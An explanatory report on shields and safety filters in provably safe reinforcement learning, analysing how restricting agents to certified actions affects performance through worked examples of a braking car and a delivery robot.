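# The performance cost of restricting agents to provably safe actions

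## What does it mean to allow an agent only provably safe actions?

An agent is a program that chooses actions, such as a controller that steers a car or flies a drone. In provably safe reinforcement learning, engineers place a checker between the agent and the world. The checker contains a model of how the world responds to actions and a rule about what must never happen. It allows an action only if it can prove from the model that the action will not lead to a violation of the rule. Computer scientists call this checker a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter. The restriction provides a guarantee that training alone does not, but it may also reduce performance, since the checker sometimes rejects the action that would have done the job best.

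The idea predates modern machine learning. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham described supervisors that disable some of a lower-level controller's actions, and in 2015 Bloem and colleagues computed shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied a shield to an agent while it was learning. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a similar design built on a theorem prover, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the field in Communications of the ACM.

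### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a car, perhaps its position and speed), picks an action (such as pressing the accelerator or the brake), and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The environment then moves to a new state. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

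A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve chance. The return is the total reward over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

That aim does not rule out dangerous actions. Early in training, an agent tries actions more or less at random because it has to find out what they do. Punishing bad actions through the reward helps, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent may still choose an unsafe action after it has finished exploring.

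### Why "has not failed yet" is weaker than "safe"

A shield needs a specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. The simplest kind is a failure set, a list of states that the system must never enter. More complex rules also refer to time. Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Any breach of such rules shows up after finitely many steps. This is also true of "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", but not of "the drone arrives eventually", since no finite delay proves that it never will. Rules about time can be reduced to a failure set if the state also records the relevant history, such as how long the valve has been open.

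A safe action must keep the agent out of the failure set now and leave it able to stay out later. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a closed level crossing and must never pass the stop line. Its brakes can always slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 30 metres from the line, it has not yet broken the rule, but no driver could stop it in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the same idea to conversation: an assistant advising on heating food should specify a microwave-safe bowl before anyone puts the wrong one in the microwave.

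The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states that are not failures. It contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and the largest such set is unique. Finding a set with this property is easy. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the control-engineering literature, gives the example of a robot in a static room that avoids every collision by never moving. Finding a set large enough to be useful is much harder.

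A verifier usually cannot identify the safe set exactly. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe its output as a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the verifier has proved action a safe in state s and 0 otherwise. A zero can mean that the action is dangerous or merely that the proof did not go through. The function may err only in that direction: it may refuse a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. Writing A_φ(s) for the certified actions in state s and A_s(s) for the truly safe ones gives

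A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A.

The car shows where the gaps come from. Suppose it is 60 metres from the line, travelling at 20 metres per second, and makes one decision each second. If it holds its speed, it will be 40 metres away and will need exactly 40 metres to stop, so holding speed is safe and accelerating is not. Now suppose the engineers can prove only that the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared, perhaps because they must allow for a wet road. The verifier then assumes that the car needs 50 metres to stop from that speed, so it rejects holding speed. The gentlest braking it accepts is about 1.9 metres per second squared, so holding speed or braking more gently than that is safe but unproved.

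### How the guarantee lasts forever

The shield allows an action only if every state that could result under the model is outside the failure set and has at least one certified action. The states with at least one certified action form the certified set.

The proof that this suffices is a short induction. The agent starts in a certified state, so at least one certified action exists. The shield permits only certified actions, and these can lead only to other certified states. The same argument applies at every later step. If the episode has a fixed end, the final state only has to be free of failure, since nothing follows it. Krasowski and colleagues derive their general guarantee in this way. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the agent's proposals, so it holds from the start of training and after training ends.

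Because the certificate for one state depends on the certificates of the next, one way to avoid circularity is to work backwards from failure. The algorithm starts with the set of failed states and adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. From any remaining state, the agent can always avoid failure. For the water tank, which holds 100 litres and fills at up to 2 litres per second, the resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and there might be no outflow during that time.

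The other way uses a fallback controller, a simple policy with a known way to reach safety. For the car, this is full braking until it stops. At each step, the shield simulates the agent's proposed action followed by the fallback. If the simulated car stops short of the line, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it rejects the action and starts the fallback at once, which is sure to work because the previous step's simulation already covered this case. Hsu and colleagues call the result a recursive guarantee, meaning that if the fallback can keep the system safe from the first state, it can do so from every later one. Because time is divided into steps, the check must also rule out a failure between two steps.

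### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the ways a shield can act on a bad proposal into replacement, projection and masking. Suppose that in the earlier example of the car at 60 metres with the cautious verifier, the agent proposes to accelerate.

With replacement, the shield discards the proposed action and substitutes a certified one, which may be unrelated to the proposal. The substitute is usually the fallback, which for the car is full braking. Some designs instead choose a certified action at random, which gives a learning agent more variety. Replacement requires little verification because one certified alternative is enough.

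With projection, the shield replaces the agent's choice with the closest certified action, so the car slows at 1.9 metres per second squared. This requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for braking force but may not exist for a menu such as "turn left", "stop" and "sound the horn".

Masking limits the agent to certified commands before it chooses. In the braking example, these range from full braking to slowing by 1.9, and the agent picks the one it estimates will bring the highest reward. If its policy assigns probabilities to separate actions, the mask sets those of the forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one. Masking requires the verifier to work out a good part of the certified set at every step, and an agent with only one or two permitted actions has little to learn from. Replacement and projection, by contrast, also work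 on a finished policy that cannot be retrained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters either leave the action alone or override it entirely. Others are gentler, such as one in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) that tracks how much room would be left if the vehicle began braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter mixes the policy's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio.

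### Hard, probabilistic and soft safety

The guarantee described so far is hard, meaning that it holds for every disturbance within stated bounds, however unlikely. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance of ever entering the failure set is at most some number δ. Hsu and colleagues consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling for a car, where the deadly events are often rare. Many probabilistic shields also fix a time horizon, because a small risk that recurs at every step makes failure practically certain in the long run. Without a horizon, the rule would have to be nearly as strict as a hard one to keep the total risk within δ.

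Soft constraints don't guarantee that any individual run will be safe. The designer either subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation or sets a budget for the expected total of violations, as in a constrained Markov decision process. A budget of 0.01 expected crashes per trip is compatible with a crash on one trip in every hundred. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes budgets for allowing rare catastrophes. Soft constraints are attractive because the agent can learn from experience alone, whereas a hard guarantee requires an explicit model of the environment.

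A common design for probabilistic shields permits any action after which the agent *could* still keep the risk low. An agent that takes a small permitted gamble at every step can then exceed the overall risk limit, even though the shield approved each step. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for any tolerated failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy untouched. A shield can do both when the rule is hard and the model is known and finite.

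Their counterexample has five states. The agent reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. Each junction has a safe road and a road to certain failure, and the rule allows failure up to half the time. A policy that would take the bad road at only one junction obeys the rule, but a policy that would take it at both always fails. At the left junction, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done at the right one, so it must either block some obedient policy or let the disobedient one through. "Forbids nothing that is safe" therefore has a clear meaning for single actions under a hard rule, but not under a probabilistic one.

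### Ways of building a shield

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers that met their standard of provable safety, and the methods of verification differ widely. The main families are these:

- Temporal-logic synthesis translates a rule about time into a game between the agent and its environment, then computes every move that keeps the agent from losing.
- Reachability analysis calculates which states the system might enter under all permitted disturbances, or works backwards from the failure set to the states with no escape.
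- A control barrier function gives each state a number that is zero at the edge of a known safe set, and the filter admits only actions under which that number falls slowly enough never to drop below zero.
- Predictive filters search at each step for a short plan that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal and ends in a set of states already known to be safe.
- Theorem proving derives, from equations of motion, a condition that makes an action safe, and the shield tests each proposal against that condition.

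All of these methods become harder to apply as the system grows, but for small discrete problems, software now automates most of the process. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool in which the user supplies a model, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps" and a risk threshold such as 0.05. The tool calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. The user still has to write the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise.

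### What every proof depends on

According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee states the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified kind of failure. They reject some critics' reading of guarantees as claims to absolute safety. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain, which may include the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other traffic.

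The model has to include everything the real system can do that matters for safety. It can otherwise be much simpler than reality, and it can allow outcomes that would never happen. In the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour of the environment outside the model counts as a win for the agent in the game that produces the shield. If the real tank could fill at 3 litres per second, the proof would still be valid, but the tank could overflow.

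The specification has to describe the harm that people care about. A car proven never to cross the stop line may still brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. Engineers also often narrow the specification, for example by leaving out collisions that other road users cause.

A shield's guarantee depends on perception supplying the right state. The shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a camera has correctly recognised the object ahead. Suppose the car's sensors report 60 metres to the line when the true distance is 45. The shield accepts gentle braking, and one second later the car is 26 metres from the line and needs 33 to stop. Some of the information the proof needs may not be visible at all. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain.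 A filter can allow for this by tracking every state consistent with its measurements and accepting only actions proved safe in all of them. Poorer sensors leave more possible states to cover, so fewer actions pass.

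## What is lost, and how should the loss be measured?

A shielded agent can fall short of the best possible return for several reasons. If the rule forbids the most rewarding behaviour, only changing the rule will help. If that behaviour is safe but the verifier cannot prove it, engineers need a better verifier. If the shield would allow it but the agent has not found it, the agent needs more or better training. The literature has no standard way of dividing a loss among these causes, so this report uses this division as a bookkeeping convention.

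### Specification, conservatism and learning

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building site. It earns 100 for each delivery, loses 1 for each step, and must never fall. The shortest route takes 10 steps along a ledge, where the robot falls on one trip in a hundred and forfeits the 100. If the step penalty applies to all ten steps even when the robot falls, its expected return is 0.99 × 100 − 10 = 89. Another route avoids the ledge, takes 14 steps and cannot lead to a fall. The verifier cannot prove that this route is safe, perhaps because its model allows for stronger wind than the site ever gets, and the shortest route it accepts takes 20 steps. After training, the shielded agent still averages 22 steps.

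| Behaviour | Steps | Chance of a fall | Expected return | Return if each fall costs a further 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 1% | 89 | 79 |
| Truly safe route | 14 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Certified route | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Trained shielded agent | 22 | 0 | 78 | 78 |

The specification cost is the best return of any policy minus the best return of any truly safe policy, here 89 − 86 = 3. The conservatism cost is the further drop to the best policy that the verifier accepts, 86 − 80 = 6. The learning cost is the gap between that policy and what the agent achieves after training, 80 − 78 = 2. Together they make up the 11 points between the best unrestricted policy and the agent that the deployer actually gets. Writing J for expected return,

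J(best) − J(trained) = [J(best) − J(safe)] + [J(safe) − J(certified)] + [J(certified) − J(trained)].

The first two costs cannot be negative, because each restriction only removes policies, and the best policy that remains cannot outperform the best in the original set. Conservatism cost can be very large. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious safety function might leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. Conservatism cost can also be zero, as it is for the perfect shield in a theorem by Oh and colleagues.

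A shield also requires ongoing computation and engineering work, and it adds delay. The sum excludes these because nobody has a way to convert engineering time into an equivalent number of robot steps.

The specification cost depends heavily on how the reward treats failure. If the company deducts 1,000 from the reward for each fall, on top of the lost fee, the short route is worth only 79. The 14-step route is then the best unrestricted policy, so the specification cost is zero. The rule, the site, the conservatism cost of 6 and the learning cost of 2 do not change. Any deduction above 300 has this effect, because the short route was only 3 points ahead and has a 1% chance of a fall.

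*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for deterministic systems in which failure occurs within a fixed number of steps, T, of becoming unavoidable. For every failure penalty above some finite threshold, the best policy is safe and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. The paper's formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. When T is 50, this factor is about 1.7 for γ = 0.99 but 194 for γ = 0.9, so agents that heavily discount the future may need very large penalties.

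Where accidents happen by chance, the fine must also deter rare risks. A fourth route that took 11 steps and caused a fall once in 10,000 trips would be worth 88.99, and the fine per fall would have to exceed 29,900 before the robot preferred the truly safe route. A fine that large can interfere with training, as Massiani and colleagues acknowledge, so a designer who uses it to remove the specification cost may incur part of that cost again as learning cost.

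### Why an experiment can report a negative cost

Outside small problems, experimenters rarely know the best possible return, so they train one agent with a shield and one without, and compare the two. Suppose the unshielded robot reaches only 75 because it spent much of its training falling off the ledge. The shielded robot, at 78, looks 3 points better, even though the restriction lowers the best possible return by 9 points.

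The unshielded agent earns the best unrestricted return minus its own learning cost. The shielded agent earns the same best return minus all three costs. Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured loss = specification cost + conservatism cost + shielded learning cost − unshielded learning cost.

For the robots this is 3 + 6 + 2 − 14 = −3. A deployer with a fixed training budget gains those 3 points, but the gain may disappear with a better algorithm or a longer run, because the unshielded robot can improve towards 89 while the shielded one can never pass 80.

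Oh and colleagues report that a safety filter improved performance. In their Circle task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast along a circle enclosed by a square wall. One filter simulated each action followed by a fallback, and the car using it finished with a significantly higher return than the unfiltered car. They suggest that the filter cut out unproductive exploration near the wall. The unfiltered car was free to drive exactly as the filtered car did, so it must have settled on a worse way of driving than the best available to it, even though its return had levelled off, which usually suggests that learning is complete.

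The measured loss also depends on which unshielded agents are used for comparison. Krasowski and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to hover, using five learning algorithms. When the reward included a small penalty for each intervention, agents with replacement or projection shields outscored the average of the five unshielded baselines. The baselines still broke the safety rule after training had converged. One unshielded algorithm learned much faster than the other four. Including slow learners in the average raises the last term of the formula, and therefore the shield's apparent benefit.

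The performance lost to conservatism is easier to isolate if the rule and the learning algorithm stay the same and only the information available to the verifier changes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in three small environments, including versions of the game Pacman. One shield was given the true probability of every outcome. The others estimated a range for each probability from between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, and guarded against the worst case in that range. With few samples, the ranges were wide, rewards were low, and in one environment no shield could meet the required safety level. As the number of samples increased, rewards approached those under the shield with the true probabilities.

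### The price of permitted risk

So far the rule has been absolute. A constrained Markov decision process sets a budget for harm instead. With a cost function c(s, a) that scores harm separately from reward, and a budget d, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected total of c under policy π. If c is 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, C is the chance of a fall per trip. Oh and colleagues describe hard safety as the limiting case in which the budget is exactly zero.

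When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, it explained constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine and accepts whatever collision rate results. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for the constrained version in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* because a designer can't work out before training which fine will produce the desired level of safety.

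The delivery robot can make the best use of a risk budget by mixing routes. If it takes the short route on a fraction q of its trips and the truly safe one otherwise, its chance of a fall is 0.01q and its expected return is 86 + 3q. With a permitted risk of d, the best return is therefore 86 + 300d, until d reaches 1% and the robot can take the short route every time. Up to that point, each 0.1 percentage point of permitted risk adds 0.3 to the return. Such mixing is typical. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a standard result that some random mix of two deterministic strategies is optimal in a finite problem with one constraint.

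Economists call the value of relaxing a limit slightly its shadow price. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines it as the value of one additional unit of the constrained resource, and notes that it is zero when the limit is not binding. Here it is 300 per expected fall, the same number as the break-even fine. The two coincide because the usual method of solution replaces the constraint with a fine, λ, and maximises

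J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

Learning algorithms based on this formula raise λ when the agent exceeds its budget and lower it when the agent is under budget. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), a high final λ means that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce that cost.

Even the right penalty does not enforce the risk budget. At 300 per fall, the short route along the ledge and the truly safe route are both worth 86, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted mix of the two to taking the ledge every time. Massiani and colleagues construct a two-action example with the same tie and conclude that penalties alone are unsuitable when the permitted risk is above zero.

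A shield can enforce such a budget if it tracks the remaining risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the best policy inside such a shield solves the constrained problem, provided the lowest achievable risk in each state is known exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the design to uncertain probabilities. At each step the agent must assign a risk allowance to each possible next state, and the expected allowance may not exceed the risk it has left. This avoids the difficulty that Heck and colleagues found with two junctions, because the agent commits in advance to, for example, certain failure on the left and none on the right.

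A single shadow price can mislead anyone deciding how far to loosen a rule. Because policies can be mixed, each additional unit of permitted risk raises the best return by no more than the previous one did. With the 11-step route included, the first 0.01 percentage point of risk raises the robot's return from 86 to 88.99, and the next 0.99 points add only 0.01 to the return.

A conservative verifier also makes allowing more risk look more beneficial than it is. In the original example, if the robot must use the certified 20-step route whenever it avoids the ledge, its best return is 80 + 900d, and each 0.1 percentage point of risk adds 0.9 to the return instead of 0.3. A better verifier would then provide two thirds of the apparent benefit of loosening the rule, without any falls.

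### Choices that change the reported cost

The measured loss depends on the baseline. The same trained robot scores 11 points below the best policy, 8 below the best safe policy and 3 above the unshielded learner. Theorists often compare against the best safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines regret as the reward lost over all training episodes relative to the best policy that obeys the constraint. Regret defined this way leaves out the reward lost by obeying the constraint, so it can be low even when that loss is large.

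*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) uses yet another baseline, the finished policy to which engineers attach the filter. It proves that the loss is at most

√2 · γε√δ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount by which one action can be better or worse than the policy's average behaviour in a state, and δ limits how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities. The bound is very loose for patient agents. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 it permits a loss of 1,400, although an agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step cannot collect more than 100 in total.

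The measured loss also depends on whether failure ends the episode. In Safety Gym, collisions add to a separate cost and leave the task reward alone, so a reckless agent can still score well. Oh and colleagues instead stopped the unfiltered car's episode at its first violation, which acted as a hidden penalty by cutting off all later reward. Ending episodes this way tends to shrink the specification cost. It can also help the baseline learn. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) explains that early termination shortens episodes and leaves fewer policies to search. But if every step carries a penalty, ending the episode can reward failure, as when a lost delivery robot with more than 100 steps left would score higher by walking off the ledge.

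Results also depend on when experimenters measure them. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's task performance, its compliance with the constraints, and the average safety cost over the whole of training. Oh and colleagues compared their agents after 100,000 steps on a task called Goal, in which the car drives to a fixed spot while avoiding pillars. An algorithm that learns under a budget for expected violations was far behind then, but it caught up when trained to convergence. The 100,000 steps exclude the 2 million used to train the filter's fallback policy. A filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so the share of those 2 million steps that belongs to any one task depends on how often engineers reuse the filter.

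Finally, an evaluator must decide whether to count successes that broke the rule. Suppose the rule bans the robot from the ledge, and half the site's addresses lie beyond it. An unshielded robot delivers nearly every parcel, and a shielded one delivers half. The restriction lowers the success rate by about 50 percentage points if all deliveries count, but not at all if only deliveries that obeyed the rule count. Some tests of language-model agents report the two rates separately.

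Looking only at returns can obscure the same problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested a shield that treated its best estimate of each probability as exact. It often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with small or moderate samples, so a ranking by reward alone would have favoured it. They used 15 evaluation episodes, which is enough to expose a shield that fails often but not one that fails rarely. A robot that takes the ledge every time, with a 1% risk of falling on each trip, has an 86% chance of completing 15 trips without a fall. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 trips without a fall.

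## Can the restriction cost nothing in principle?

If a rule forbids failure outright, a good enough shield does not reduce performance below that of the best policy that obeys the rule, as Oh and colleagues proved in 2025. Their theorem shows that such a shield has no conservatism cost and, with enough training, no learning cost. It doesn't cover the specification cost, because it compares the shielded agent only with the best safe policy. When a rule tolerates some risk, avoiding a performance loss is harder, and the result depends on how the shield distributes the permitted risk.

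### The perfect shield

Oh and colleagues define a safety-critical Markov decision process as an ordinary one with a failure set added. The task is to maximise expected return using only policies whose probability of ever entering the failure set is zero. As before, A_s(s) contains the safe actions in state s, which are those that can lead only to states in the safe set Ω.

A shield can be written as a function σ that takes the state and the agent's proposal and returns the action to execute. The shield is perfect if, in every state in Ω,

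- σ(s, a) is safe, whatever action a the agent proposes, and
- σ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

For the car 60 metres from the level crossing, a perfect shield lets the agent hold its speed or brake as gently as it chooses. If the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield substitutes a safe action, but the definition of a perfect shield does not specify which one.

The next step is to treat the shield as part of the environment. In this filtered process the agent can propose anything, but the next state and the reward both depend on σ(s, a). The agent therefore faces an ordinary learning problem with no safety rule in it. The theorem makes three claims:

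1. **Safety:** whatever policies the learning algorithm tries, the system never leaves Ω.
2. **Convergence:** an algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed dynamics, discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. **Optimality:** if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same shield, is safe and comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original process.

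### Why the best values coincide

The safety claim follows from the induction described earlier. The convergence claim holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process, so existing proofs apply once σ(s, a) replaces a.

The optimality claim rests on the Bellman equation, which expresses the best value of a state through the best values of the states that can follow it. For the safety-critical process the equation is

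V(s) = max over a in A_s(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

and for the filtered process it is

V(s) = max over a in A of { r(s, σ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As the proposal ranges over all of A, the executed action ranges over exactly A_s(s): no unsafe action gets through, and every safe action gets through when the agent proposes it. Both maxima therefore cover the same options. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values agree in every state of Ω.

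The best value is the same whether the shield replaces an unsafe action with full braking, the closest safe action or a random safe action, although one replacement may be easier to learn with than another. The shield has to stay on after training, because an agent whose reckless proposals were always turned into good actions had no reason to stop making them.

The agent also has to train with the shield in place. Suppose engineers train the delivery robot without a shield, so that it learns to take the ledge, and then add a perfect shield. The robot keeps trying the ledge and the shield keeps stopping it, so it loses a point per step and never delivers, even though the safe 14-step route is open. Oh and colleagues cite reports of similar "chattering" as one reason people believe that filters harm performance. If the shield had been on during training, the lost points would have taught the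 robot to take the 14-step route.

### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that a perfect shield is available, which requires exact knowledge of Ω. Engineers can rarely compute Ω exactly, and the Safety Gymnasium experiments that accompany the theorem used learned approximations. Those experiments can show that an approximate shield works well on a task, but they do not test a perfect one.

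Every episode must also start in Ω. If a car starts 30 metres from the line at 20 metres per second, the shield has no safe action to return.

The environment, the reward and the shield must all stay fixed. Stronger winds at the building site may change both the safe set and the best route. A shield that improves during training also breaks the assumption, because the effects of the agent's proposals then change over time. Designers can sometimes fix this by including the changing condition, such as wind strength, in the state.

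Finally, the convergence claim holds only under the conditions of the proof it relies on. Q-learning with a table of values, for example, must keep trying every action in every state and shrink its updates at a suitable rate. The theorem gives no speed of convergence, so an agent with a fixed training budget can still have a large learning cost.

The delivery robot's specification cost of 3 remains even when every assumption holds. Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", but this is true only among policies that already obey the rule. The full cost falls to zero if the reward also makes a safe policy the best of all policies, safe or unsafe, as the fine of 1,000 per fall did for the robot.

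### A shield that is valid but not perfect

Most verifiers certify only some of the safe actions, so the executed action comes from A_φ(s) instead of A_s(s). The same proof holds for the smaller set and shows that the agent converges to the best *certified* policy. More training therefore cannot remove the delivery robot's conservatism cost of 6.

However, a shield can reject any number of safe actions without reducing reward, as long as it allows every action in one best safe policy. The robot's verifier could fail to certify a hundred detours without any loss if it certified the 14-step route. The number of wrongly blocked actions can therefore be a poor guide to lost reward, because permissiveness matters only near the behaviour that earns the most.

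Small losses can add up, though. Suppose that in every certified state, some certified action has a long-term value at most ε below that of the best safe action. The total loss is then at most ε / (1 − γ) by a standard argument, where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 100ε when γ is 0.99.

### When the rule tolerates some risk

Heck and colleagues showed that in some environments, no shield can be perfect under a probabilistic rule. A shield observes only the path the agent took, so its decision at one junction must depend on an assumption about the junctions the agent never reached.

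Suppose a dispatcher sends the delivery robot north or south with equal probability. Each direction has a safe path and a shortcut with a 2% chance of a fall. After allowing for falls, the northern shortcut is worth 4 points more than the safe path, and the southern one 10 points more. The rule permits a 1% chance of a fall per trip. If the robot always takes the shortcut in one direction and the safe path in the other, its overall risk is 1%, the most the rule permits, because it goes each way only half the time. Taking the shortcut in both directions raises the risk to 2%.

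Heck and colleagues describe two simple shields. The optimistic one calculates risk as if the agent took the safest action everywhere else. It permits both the northern and southern shortcuts because each adds only 1%, so the total risk can reach 2%. The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent took the most dangerous action everywhere else. It blocks both shortcuts because, when it evaluates either one, the other already accounts for the allowed 1%.

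Between these extremes are shields that set a limit at each junction in advance. A shield might permit the northern shortcut with probability up to p and the southern one with probability up to 1 − p. The greatest possible risk is then

½ × 2% × p + ½ × 2% × (1 − p) = 1%

for every p between 0 and 1. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated: it is safe, and no safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. Raising either limit would break the rule unless the designer lowered the other.

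| Shield | Northern shortcut | Southern shortcut | Greatest risk | Best gain over the safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Never | Never | 0% | 0 |
| Saturated, p = 1 | Always allowed | Never | 1% | 2 |
| Saturated, p = ½ | Up to half the time | Up to half the time | 1% | 3.5 |
| Saturated, p = 0 | Never | Always allowed | 1% | 5 |
| Optimistic | Always allowed | Always allowed | 2% | 7 |

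No saturated shield in the table is more permissive than another, because each allows some policy that the others block. Yet the best gain possible under each shield ranges from 2 to 5. The best obedient policy gains 5, so the conservatism cost is 0 for the shield with p = 0 and 3 for the one with p = 1. To choose the best shield, engineers must know that the southern shortcut is worth more. But under a hard rule, they can build the perfect shield without knowing anything about the reward.

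Saturated shields exist for every finite model and every risk limit, but the general existence proof does not show how to compute one. Heck and colleagues build toward one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, go through a log of an agent's past choices, and add each choice if even the worst policy this would allow still obeys the rule. The order of the log matters because if the northern shortcut appears first, the shield allows it and must later block the more valuable southern one.

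The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. If it updated during a trip, it could permit the northern shortcut for a robot sent north and the southern shortcut for a robot sent south. Each update would look safe, but the policy as a whole would carry a 2% risk.

The method gained most when the rule was loose. In a simulated drone-delivery task, a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk allowed 21% of the choices of an agent trained without regard to safety. The shield built from logs allowed 66% when the permitted crash probability was 20%, but only 22% when it was 1%. These figures count permitted choices and do not measure how much reward the agent recovered.

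The common design described earlier does not track past risk, so it needs less computation. However, the agent may reach a state where no action is safe enough. In such a state, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows only actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one available.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

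A designer who does not know the reward can leave the division of risk to the agent, through the allowances described earlier. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with a remaining risk budget q declares an allowance q′(s′) for each possible next state. If β(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from s′, the allowances must satisfy

q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) and Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q.

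Before the dispatcher decides, the delivery robot can declare an allowance of 0% for the north and 2% for the south, which averages 1%. If the robot then goes south, it may take the shortcut. The robot can learn from its rewards that this division is best, so it can reach the full gain of 5.

A failed state needs an allowance of 1, because failure there is certain. The expected allowance never rises, so the chance of failure cannot exceed the starting budget. The shield also does not exclude any policy that stays within the budget, because the allowance for each next state can always be set to the policy's true risk of failure from that state.

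This freedom makes learning harder because the budget adds a continuous variable to the state and the allowances enlarge the set of actions. Training may be slower as a result, according to the paper.

The argument also assumes that β is exact, but in practice software computes an upper bound on it. The paper proves that the best shielded return approaches the optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy keeps the risk strictly below the limit.

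Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put a figure on the loss in their work on robust shields, which guard against every set of probabilities in a given range. Let e be the largest error in the bound on β, and let m be the permitted risk minus the bound's value at the start. If the total return always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B × e / (e + m).

Mixing two policies shows where this comes from. The error may make the best policy that obeys the limit appear to exceed it by up to e. Replacing that policy with the safest one a fraction e / (e + m) of the time brings the apparent risk back within the limit, and each replacement lowers performance by at most 2B.

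Suppose B is 100, the rule permits a 1% risk, the bound at the start is 0.5%, and the error is 0.01 percentage points. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most 3.9. If the bound at the start were 0.99%, the same error would raise that limit to 100, which is almost no guarantee. So the guarantee can be weak even with a nearly exact verifier when the rule is close to the strictest one achievable.

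The theorem also requires the shield to have a finite model of everything relevant to safety, although the full environment may be infinite. Each history in that model must correspond to only one history in the full environment. Suppose the robot would take a risky path only for urgent parcels, and the safety model leaves out urgency. The policy might obey the rule because urgent parcels are rare, but the shield cannot establish that they are.

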